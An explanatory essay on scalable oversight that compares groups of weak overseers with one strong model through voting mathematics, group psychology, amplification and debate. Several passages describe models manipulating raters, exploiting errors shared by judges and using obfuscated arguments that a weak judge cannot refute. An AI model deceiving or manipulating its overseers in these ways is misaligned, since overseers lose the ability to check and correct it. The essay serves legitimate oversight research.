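# When Groups of Weaker Reasoners Can and Cannot Outperform One Strong Reasoner

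## The question, and what a group is compared with

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors. Several proposed solutions would use groups of weaker reasoners, human or machine, to judge, correct or train one stronger model. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The results vary a great deal with the task. They also depend on who the group is compared with, since a group can outperform each of its members and still do worse than an outsider.

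In a recent case from mathematics, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) called the release industrial pollution, because mathematicians have limited attention for reading proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) was far more welcoming and had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them. Either way, somebody has to read the manuscripts. Suppose three specialists and a few older models, none of whom could have found the argument in one of them, must decide whether it is right. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where mathematicians would check such manuscripts together.

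Some proofs can be checked without such a committee. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof fills roughly 17 million lines of code, yet two expert bodies endorsed it within a day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). They could do this because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the ones before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant to prove.

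Most work can't be checked automatically, the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give setting economic policy and securing a large computer network as examples of tasks that no single person can perform or even judge well. Researchers have proposed three main ways of using weak overseers for such tasks.

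### Amplification, debate and ensembles

In amplification, a person with a hard question gets several copies of a model as assistants. The person breaks the question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. If the question is "what are the largest risks in this hundred-page design?", the person might ask a different copy about each chapter. The group therefore has to find parts that a weaker assistant can handle, and combine the answers without missing a risk that shows up only when someone reads two chapters together.

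Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the method, two strong models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. The judge has to tell which side is defending the correct answer, but doesn't have to find that answer alone. This takes little problem-solving but a good deal of skill at following an argument, and it depends on each debater exposing the other's mistakes. The usual control is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains.

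An ensemble of weak overseers is simpler. Several people or models grade the same answer separately, and a rule such as majority vote combines their grades. The members don't have to persuade each other, but the ensemble helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine model judges from seven model families, whose errors overlapped so much that the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. The panel did about as well as its best single member, or worse.

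### Four yardsticks

Suppose four students take a 100-question test alone and score 50, 60, 60 and 80. They then take an equally hard test together and score 75. The group has beaten its members' average score of 62.5, but not the best member's score of 80. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* calls beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy.

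"Best member" can mean the member with the highest total score or, on each question, whichever member is right. If two people each know a different half of the answers, their best member scores 50 percent under the first definition and 100 percent under the second. A group can therefore show strong synergy under the first definition while wasting much of what its members know.

A third comparison is with a nominal group, in which the same number of people work alone and the experimenter pools their answers afterwards. This separates the benefit of having more people from the benefit of letting them talk. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a National Research Council chapter, gives a formula for this baseline when a puzzle has one right answer. If each person independently solves the puzzle with probability p, the chance that a group of r people contains at least one solver is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>r</sup>,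 which is 76 percent for four people when p is 0.3. The chapter reports that teams that discuss the puzzle freely do not exceed this baseline and generally fall well below it.

The fourth yardstick is a strong reasoner outside the group, a person or model more accurate on the task than any member. In the example, this could be a teacher who scores 95. Research on human groups has mostly left this comparison out. In a 1982 review, Hill sorted experiments by whether they compared the group with an individual, with the most competent individual, with pooled answers or with a mathematical model of performance. She concentrated on experiments that randomly assigned people to work alone or together, which keeps ability equal on both sides. Using a more able outsider would undo that balance. Some of the earliest studies also had a different practical aim, since they came from German educators who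 wanted to know how much schoolwork pupils should do together and how much alone.

Oversight requires the fourth comparison. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the problem as training a model to compute a function that is easy for an AI but hard for people, and then checking that the model is computing it. A panel that scores 85 when its best member scores 80 has achieved strong synergy, but a model that scores 95 will still be right more often than the panel when the two disagree. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises, tested oversight in four games and found that success fell in all of them as the overseen system became stronger.

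Amplification has to meet a lower standard at any one moment. The person and the assistants together need only outperform one copy of the current model, which is strong synergy within the group. The plan is to reach a much higher level by repeating that small gain many times, and the theoretical case for it depends on each repetition continuing to produce a gain.

### Checking an answer and finding one

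A panel that cannot match the model's answers may still be able to check them. To find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, a person can divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and will succeed at the twenty-third prime, 83. Checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Computer scientists study this difference as the question of P versus NP, and psychologists study a related difference between recall and recognition, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about chains of reasoning. A model building a chain has to discover a valid sequence of deductions, whereas a checker only has to judge whether a given sequence is valid.

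Much AI engineering relies on verifying being easier than generating, but the size of this advantage varies. It may not hold for simple facts, since a reader who does not know the year of a treaty gains little from seeing a year written down. *The Future of Facts* mentions an earlier test that found no gap between generating and verifying on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified. The advantage is also doubtful when the error is an omission. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) looks at models that write out the set of acceptable answers to a task, and their typical mistake is to leave one out. A reviewer who checks every entry on such a list can still miss the omission. An overseer reading a model's list of security risks has the same problem.

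### Steiner's types of task

Whether a group of checkers can do better than its best member depends on how their efforts can be combined on the task. Researchers still use a classification of tasks that the psychologist Ivan Steiner worked out in 1972. He first separated divisible tasks from unitary ones. Packing for a river trip is divisible, because one person can load the food while another rolls the tents. Solving a riddle is unitary, because people can't usefully split the work. He then sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine into a group result. The last column of the table below follows notes from the University of Oregon.

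| Type | How contributions combine | Everyday example | What the group can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | They add up | Shovelling snow | More than the best member |
| Compensatory | The group averages them | Guessing an animal's weight | Better than most members |
| Disjunctive | The group adopts one member's answer | Solving a riddle | The level of the best member |
| Conjunctive | Every member must succeed | Climbing a mountain on one rope | The level of the weakest member |
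| Discretionary | The group decides for itself | A band working out a song | Depends on the choice |

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) reports that the mean of a panel's forecasts beats the panel's average member in all but rare circumstances, and that the size of the benefit depends on the members' expertise and independence. The disjunctive row holds only if the group recognises its best member. A conjunctive task is easier if it is also divisible, since the group can give the easiest part to its weakest member.

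Checking the OpenAI manuscripts involves more than one of these types. Getting through all 722 is additive, so twice as many competent readers will cover about twice as much. A single proof is conjunctive in its steps, because one bad step ruins it. But the search for that bad step is disjunctive among the readers, because only one of them needs to spot it, provided the others accept that it is an error. Approving a proof is harder for a group than rejecting one, because a reader who finds a gap can point to it, while a reader who finds none may have missed it.

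Steiner also gave a formula, which Lampridis, in *Group Performance and Group Productivity*, sets out in a review of this research:

*actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss*

Potential productivity is the most that the members could achieve, given their abilities and the demands of the task. Process loss is the part of that potential they fail to achieve because they work together badly. Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, are the classic illustration. A team pulled harder than one person, but only about 75 percent as hard as its members' individual pulls added together. Some process loss comes from poor coordination, as when people pull at slightly different moments, and some from lower motivation, as when a person eases off because nobody can tell who is pulling.

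The formula has no term for a gain, so it allows a group at best to reach its potential, which on a unitary disjunctive task is the performance of its best member. Steiner's critics have some evidence that gains do occur. Hill found that the experiments supported process loss but also suggested some process gain. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) measured both and found that the balance depends on the task's complexity.

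### When a right answer can be shown to be right

Groups sometimes fail at a disjunctive task even with a solver among them. Lampridis describes experiments with the horse-trader problem, a short puzzle about buying and selling a horse, in which groups that contained a solver still got it wrong. Perhaps the solver had low status and kept quiet, or spoke up and met with disbelief. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave a general account of what a group needs in such cases. They called the property demonstrability, and in 1986 they listed four conditions for it, which Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, restate:

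1. The members agree on a system of ideas, such as algebra, for working out the answer.
2. They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. The members who have not found the answer can recognise it when they see it.
4. At least one member has the right answer and is able and willing to show the others why it is right.

An algebra problem in a class that knows algebra meets all four conditions. Laughlin called such tasks intellective. At the other end he put judgmental tasks, such as a jury's verdict, where the group succeeds by reaching agreement. One verdict may well be correct, but the jurors have no way to prove it. When an answer is obviously right once someone says it, a single correct member can persuade the group, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". When the answer is correct but less obvious, as with vocabulary questions, the correct member needs support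 from one other member. On matters of judgement, the larger faction tends to prevail. Laboratory experiments have tested these patterns in some detail.

Many tasks have some parts where members can prove a point to each other and some where they can't. In one of Laughlin's experiments, groups tried to guess a secret rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", by putting down cards and learning whether each one fitted. Members could show that a proposed rule clashed with the cards on the table. When choosing which of the remaining rules to test next, they had no such proof and often went with the majority.

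Levine and Smith stress that demonstrability depends on the people as well as the task. A proof that six number theorists can demonstrate to one another may be impossible to demonstrate to six undergraduates, because the third condition fails. This matters a great deal for oversight, since a widening gap between the model and its overseers strains that condition most. Lean avoids the difficulty in mathematics by having a program recognise correct proofs. Debate is an attempt to avoid it elsewhere, by having the debaters argue until the point in dispute is small enough for the judge to follow.

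The fourth condition is about motive, and even human teams do not always meet it. Nate Meikle, a business professor quoted in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), observes that a person may want the right answer but want to please the boss more. Levine and Smith consider a harsher case, in which rival brewers hide their good recipes or pass on false ones to keep their advantage. Still, most research on group problem solving concerns people who all want the group to succeed.

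An overseen model may be trying to get a wrong answer accepted, and the four conditions don't cover a participant who is wrong and persuasive. This doesn't require ill will. Christiano and colleagues warn that a model trained hard to earn high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate its raters. In a dialogue, the model's answers can also influence which questions come next, and so what gets checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires the limit on a false claim's chance of passing a check to hold no matter how the conversation has gone so far.

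*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often a checker accepts the worker's actual errors, since overall accuracy can hide a high rate of accepted errors. If the worker is right 95 times in 100, a checker that approves everything will be 95 percent accurate but catch no errors. Adding checkers helps only with the errors that some of them notice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all the judges moves their average score without making them disagree. Training a model to raise that average can push it towards those errors.

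## The mathematics of pooling answers

If weak reasoners each answer 60 percent of questions correctly and a strong reasoner answers 90 percent correctly, matching the strong one could take three weak ones or about forty, or no number might be enough. The number depends on whether the group can recognise a right answer when one of its members has it, and on how often the members make the same mistakes.

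### Finding an answer

The easiest case for the group is a puzzle that it solves as soon as one member does. Its chance of success is then given by the nominal-group formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, where (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that all n people fail. The formula goes back to Lorge and Solomon (1955), who wanted to know in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* whether discussion adds anything to members' individual ability. For the 60 percent reasoners, the formula gives 84 percent with two people and 94 percent with three, so three are enough to pass the strong reasoner. If p is 0.3, six people reach 88 percent and seven reach 92. If p is 0.01, it takes 230 people to reach 90 percent, and if p is zero, a group of any size will fail.

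Under the formula, a group succeeds whenever at least one of its answers is right. But if three people give three different answers and one is right, the group still has to pick that one.

Lorge and Solomon tested the formula on an older experiment by Shaw, who gave three river-crossing and disc-moving puzzles to 21 people working alone and to five groups of four. On the first puzzle 14 percent of the individuals succeeded. The formula then predicts 46 percent for groups of four, and three of the five groups succeeded. On the third puzzle it predicts 33 percent, and two of the five succeeded. With so few groups, both results fit. The second puzzle was the awkward one, because no individual solved it and three groups did. Taken literally, p was zero and the groups should all have failed. (Twenty-one people is a small sample, though. If one person in ten could solve the puzzle, there would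 still be an 11 percent chance that none of the 21 did.)

Their second model allows for this by splitting the puzzle into stages. If one member can do only the first stage and another can do only the second, neither can solve the puzzle alone, but together they can. When the stages are independent, the group has to get through each of them, and its chance of success is the product of the separate chances:

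*P = [1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>n</sup>] × [1 − (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>n</sup>] × …*

With two stages, Lorge and Solomon could reproduce the group results closely. But they had to guess how many people could do one stage and not the other, and they chose guesses that fitted, so this shows only that pooled ability could explain the data. The algebra still shows that dividing a problem can let a group solve it when no member could do so alone (p = 0), provided somebody can do each part and the group can tell when a part is done.

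### Voting

When nobody can recognise the right answer, the group can vote. The basic result on voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100 percent.

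The reason is the law of large numbers. Votes of this kind behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the more likely the majority is to be correct. Three 60 percent voters produce a correct majority if all three are right, which has probability 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 0.432. The total is 64.8 percent, only 4.8 points better than a single voter. Accuracy rises slowly after that, and the group needs 41 voters to pass the strong reasoner, when its majority is correct 90.3 percent of the time.

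A very large group of independent voters will almost always choose correctly by majority, even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 independent voters who are each right 51 percent of the time would choose wrongly less than once in a billion decisions. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since no electorate is that reliable.

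When each voter is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes a correct majority less likely. Forty-one voters who are each right 40 percent of the time will produce a correct majority in fewer than one case in ten. On questions with many possible answers, a group can choose correctly by plurality even if most of its members are wrong, because the wrong votes may be spread across several answers. That advantage disappears if the wrong votes gather on one tempting answer.

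### When voters make the same mistakes

Keeping voters apart does not make them independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, while preventing them from conferring. The advisers have all read the same bank balance sheets and learned the same theories, so if the balance sheets are misleading, most of them will be wrong together. Even bad weather that gives them all headaches would make their errors correlated.

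In the running example, suppose voters are right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. Each voter's average is still 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent. The majority vote of a large panel will nearly always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the trap questions. As the panel grows, its accuracy therefore climbs towards 80 percent but never passes it, so no panel of these voters can match the strong reasoner.

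| Voters | Majority correct if independent | Majority correct with trap questions | Effective number of voters with trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 68.1% | 3.0 |
| 11 | 75.3% | 74.0% | 4.1 |
| 21 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 4.8 |
| 41 | 90.3% | 79.7% | 5.3 |

The two cases give the same result with three voters and differ by only a fifth of a point with five. A small panel can therefore match Condorcet's prediction even when a panel of 41 would fall short of it.

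The last column uses a standard formula. Let r be the correlation between any two voters' errors, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 meaning that they are always right or wrong together. The average of k independent votes has a variance of v/k, where v is the variance of one vote. With correlation r, the variance of the average is (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). Setting that equal to the variance for some number of independent votes gives the effective number of voters:

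*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)*

As k grows, this approaches 1/r. In the example, two voters are both right on 40 percent of questions, compared with 36 percent if they were independent. This gives r = 1/6, so any number of these voters is worth at most six independent ones. At r = 0.44, nine voters are worth about two, which is roughly the result for the nine-judge panel in the previous section.

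The effective number describes how much the vote share varies by chance, but it is a poor guide to how often the majority will be right. The majority of five independent voters, each 60 percent accurate, would be right 68 percent of the time, while the majority of the 41 voters in the table, whose effective number is 5.3, is right almost 80 percent of the time. Two panels with the same r can also have very different limits, because the limit depends on the share of questions on which most voters are wrong.

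In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a large group does worse than a single voter. Each voter is right 99 percent of the time on the easy half of the questions and 49 percent of the time on the hard half, which averages to 74 percent. The majority vote of a very large group is right on almost every easy question but wrong on almost every hard one, so it is right only about 50 percent of the time.

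Their own theorem replaces Condorcet's premises with weaker ones. Votes need to be independent only once the problem and all shared influences on the voters are held fixed, and voters must face problems they are good at more often than problems they are equally bad at. Under these premises, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the share of problems that are easy plus half the share on which voters are right exactly half the time. If 80 percent of problems are easy and the rest are hard, the limit is 80 percent.

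The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that there is almost never a reading of Condorcet's original premises under which voters are both independent and more likely to be right than wrong. Independence becomes plausible when the description of a question includes everything that influences the voters. But some questions described in that much detail will include misleading evidence, and voters are usually wrong on those.

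### Giving better reasoners more weight

Giving the strong reasoner and weak voters equal votes on the same panel can be a serious mistake. A majority vote of the strong reasoner and two independent 60 percent voters is right 79 percent of the time, 11 points less than the strong reasoner alone. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, notes that Condorcet's result that accuracy rises steadily with group size fails once members differ in competence.

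The best weights follow from a short calculation. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely at the start. If a reasoner with accuracy p chooses A, that choice is p/(1 − p) times as likely when A is right as when B is right. For independent reasoners these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each reasoner should get a vote with weight

*w = ln(p / (1 − p))*

and the group should adopt the answer with the larger total. That is always the more probable answer, so no other rule can be right more often.

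A 60 percent voter has a weight of 0.41 and the 90 percent reasoner a weight of 2.20. If five weak voters all disagree with the strong reasoner, their combined weight is only 2.03, so the group should keep the strong reasoner's answer. A sixth raises the total to 2.43, and the group should then choose the weak voters' answer, though it will be right only 56 percent of the time. Six weak voters rarely all disagree with the strong reasoner, so adding them raises the group's accuracy only from 90 percent to about 90.1 percent.

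The strong reasoner is worth only between five and six weak votes here, even though it took 41 weak voters to match it, because weak votes mostly cancel each other out. A panel of 41 has an average margin of only about eight votes in favour of the right answer, and on many questions the margin is smaller than six.

Shared mistakes also change how much a unanimous vote should count. Suppose the weak voters face the trap questions described above, while the strong reasoner is right 90 percent of the time on every kind of question. If three weak voters agree, the odds that they are right are about 2.2 to 1. Those odds fall as the unanimous panel grows, because near-total agreement becomes a sign of a trap. A panel of eleven or more that agrees is more likely to be wrong than right. The strong reasoner's odds are 9 to 1, so a unanimous weak panel should not overrule it, whatever its size.

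Setting these weights also requires knowing each member's accuracy. A group can estimate it from past questions with known answers, if the new questions are similar. For work that nobody in the group can check, there may be no past questions with known answers.

### The selection ceiling

Majority voting, weighted voting and appointing a leader all end with the group adopting an answer that some member gave. Any rule of this kind fails when every member is wrong. If c is the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which that happens, and s is how often the rule picks a right answer when there is one to pick, then

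*accuracy = (1 − c) × s*

This is an identity, so it holds whether or not the reasoners' errors are independent. Since s can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1 − c. Three independent 60 percent reasoners are all wrong on 6.4 percent of questions, so their ceiling is 93.6 percent, the same figure as in the Lorge-Solomon formula. Majority voting gets them 64.8 percent. They would gain the other 28.8 points if they could always recognise the right answer when one of them had it. With the trap questions, all three are wrong 12.4 percent of the time and the ceiling falls to 87.6 percent, so even a perfect judge choosing among their answers would not match the strong reasoner. A fourth member would bring the ceiling back above 90 percent.

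A low co-failure rate is necessary for a selecting group to do well, but it guarantees very little, especially on yes-or-no questions. If one reviewer approves every proof and another rejects every proof, they are never both wrong, so their ceiling is 100 percent even though neither can tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

A group can exceed the ceiling by producing an answer that no member gave. If two people guess that an ox weighs 500 and 600 kilograms and it weighs 550, their average is right although both guesses were wrong. Joining the stages of a puzzle can also produce a new answer, as in Shaw's second puzzle. How often language models are all wrong together has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

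### Errors in a chain of steps

A long proof or a large piece of software can fail because of one bad step. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all 100 are right with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent.

If three independent workers do each step and take a majority vote before going on, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The chain then succeeds 97 percent of the time, with three times the work, because voting at every step stops an error before later steps build on it. If the three workers each complete the whole chain and vote only on the final result, at least two of them will have it right just 30 percent of the time, which is worse than using one worker.

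Splitting a task helps in this way only if each step is easy for the workers. If voters are each right 60 percent of the time, a 100-step chain would need more than 200 of them at every step to reach the strong reasoner's 90 percent. Voting can also fail because of a single step that most workers get wrong. Suppose workers get 99 of the steps right 99 percent of the time, but the remaining step only 20 percent of the time. One worker completes the chain correctly in 7 percent of cases, and three voters per step raise that to 10 percent. With seven voters per step it drops to about 3 percent, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard step. A later section describes the results of step-by-step voting in a working system.

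### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared mistakes do so much damage, a group might do better to choose members who differ from one another, even if they are less able. The best-known argument for this is a theorem in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They model a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and a problem solver as a rule that starts from one solution and moves to another at least as good. When one member gets stuck, the next continues from the solution that member reached.

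*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, whose values are ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Solver 1 can move from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can move only from b to c. Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 reaches a value of 0.75 and solver 2 reaches 0.69. Two copies of solver 1 do no better than one, because both get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, so they outperform the two copies despite having lower average ability.

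Hong and Page generalise this under three main assumptions:

1. The problem is difficult, meaning that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
2. The pool of solvers is diverse, meaning that for every solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
3. One solver is better on average than all the others.

They then draw one group at random from the pool, and form another by drawing a much larger number of solvers and keeping the best. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group does better. A large enough random group contains the full range of solvers, so it never gets stuck. The group of the best fills up with copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

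They also ran a simulation in which solvers looked for high points on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step sizes, chosen from 1 to 12, and kept moving as long as one of its steps led higher. Teams of the ten best solvers reached an average height of 92.6, and teams of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.5.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) gives a counterexample showing that the theorem is false as stated, because two solutions may have equal value and the group can then move back and forth between them forever. Assuming that no two solutions tie fixes this, but the repaired theorem seemed trivial to her because its assumptions already imply that the whole pool always succeeds and that copies of the best solver sometimes fail. She illustrates the role of copies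 with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include well over fifty copies of the best one, so "the best fifty" are all the same solver, which would not happen in real hiring.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation but disputed the explanation. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group, so she attributed the gain to randomness. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve an algorithm.

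Others have partly defended the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, report that Page found the problem of ties easy to work around, and that Kuehn argued the remaining objections do little harm to the theorem's use in political theory. In their own replication, the random group won in 97.6 percent of 1,000 runs. They also answer the point about randomness well. Groups chosen to cover as much of the available range of step sizes as possible did significantly better than random groups, so the benefit seems to come from coverage, which Hong and Page's measure of diversity tracked badly.

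But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the landscape. On purely random heights, doing well on one ring doesn't predict doing well on the next, so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. Skill carried over between rings when the researchers smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring points had similar heights, and past a certain smoothness the group of the best did slightly better than random groups. Giving solvers a wider range of step sizes restored the advantage of random groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that these models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Romaniega proves a theorem in which ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic, including no clones.

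For a group of weak overseers, the theorem has two gaps, even if its critics are wrong about everything else. First, it compares groups drawn from one pool, and its first assumption excludes anyone who always finds the best solution. Thompson points out that a solver who checked all 2,000 points would do at least as well as any team in the simulation. Second, the theorem assumes that all members value solutions in the same way and never make things worse. This means everyone can tell a better answer from a worse one, which weak overseers often can't do. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* makes the related argument that applying the theorem to politics relies on an "oracle assumption" and so underestimates how complex political problems are.

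*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) observes that the theorem also cannot apply to choices between two options, which rules out verdicts such as "this proof is correct". With only two options, the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because the difficulty assumption requires every solver to get stuck at the wrong option and the diversity assumption requires at least one solver to move away from it.

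Karge models the trade-off between ability and diversity in voting. Each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader instead of using their own judgement, and a group is more diverse if its members copy less. Suppose 100 voters copy the leader 20 percent of the time and, when they judge for themselves, are 50 percentage points more likely to choose the right option than any wrong one. Raising that margin to 60 points helps about as much as cutting the copying from 20 percent to just under 15. This compares guaranteed minimum success rates, which allow for a leader who endorses only wrong options. If the leader were usually right, copying would do less harm, and improving the voters' judgement could help more than reducing copying.

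## What the theory of amplification and debate assumes

A group that can only choose among its members' answers fails when all of them are wrong. Amplification tries to get past this limit by building an answer out of parts, and debate by leaving most of the work to two strong models. In theory, both could greatly extend what a weak overseer can do, but only if the task and the participants meet demanding conditions.

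### Amplification, round by round

Paul Christiano's scheme begins with a person and a simple model. In each round, the person splits a question among copies of the model and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model on the results and use copies of it in the next round. Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions and each new model is as good as the group it was trained on. After one round, the model is as good as a person with ten simple assistants. After two, it is as good as a person with ten assistants who each have ten assistants, a tree of 111 workers. After six rounds, the tree has more than a million workers, although each round used only one person and ten copies.

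In the ideal limit, every worker in the tree is a copy of the same person and can ask further copies questions. Christiano named this HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". Amplification aims at this ideal, though nobody could build it. Since each worker is the same well-meaning person, the hope is that the tree will keep that person's aims while solving problems the person could never solve alone.

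*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) states the main assumption, which is that people who can't answer a question can still find subquestions whose answers would let them work it out. This has to hold at every level of the tree, so the subquestions must themselves divide until each is small enough for one worker. One worker must also be able to combine the answers. That is easy if the worker only has to add up ten numbers, but may be hard if the ten answers are about an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

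Mistakes can also spread through the tree, as they do through a chain of steps. If any error spoils the result, 111 workers who each err 1 percent of the time give the right answer only 33 percent of the time. Voting on each part would help less here, because copies of one person are likely to make the same mistakes.

Researchers call the general idea *Factored Cognition*, also the title of a series of essays on it. Debate relies on a similar idea, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes, because it narrows a large dispute to a claim that is easy to verify.

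### How a weak judge can settle a long dispute

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out how much debate could achieve. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer for the judge to check, the pair can solve the problems in NP, such as finding the factors of 8,051.

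Adding an opponent extends the range of problems debate can solve. Alice now has to make a claim that survives every reply Bob could give, then defend it against every reply to her defence, and so on. According to the theorem, if the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

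The board game Go shows why this is plausible. A beginner can't tell whether an expert's opening move is good, because that depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but can watch two experts play the game out and count the score.

Counting prime numbers works similarly. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and claims 15 below 50 and 11 above. One of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to the 11. Alice then claims 6 between 50 and 74 and 5 between 75 and 99, and Bob points to the 5. After a few more rounds she is left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

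The same method can settle a dispute about a program that runs for a million steps. Alice states the program's result and what was in its memory after step 500,000. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about 20 halvings only one step is left, because 2<sup>20</sup> is just over a million. A billion steps would take only 30 halvings. The judge carries out the remaining step and sees who is right. If Alice was honest from the start, any step Bob could lead the judge to will be correct.

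*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every operation in the computation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. For a computation with s elementary operations, the judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations. These bits give the location of the operation Bob named, the result Alice claimed for it, and its two inputs.

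Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the million-step example, Bob can't choose the right half unless he knows what should have been in memory at step 500,000. The PSPACE theorem also assumes optimal play, which trained models may not reach. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any given setting.

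The judge also has to get the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true premise because it conflicts with what they already believe, even when both debaters accept it. Chance events are a further problem for halving. If Alice simulates a thousand coin tosses and reports a thousand heads, the whole run is absurd, but Bob can't point to any single toss that is wrong.

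### When nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers could counter most of them with new rules. For example, if a debater makes a vague statement and later reinterprets it, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

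They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion, with a fatal error in one of its many steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

The illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who says it has no prime factors can pick some number X and claim that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor.

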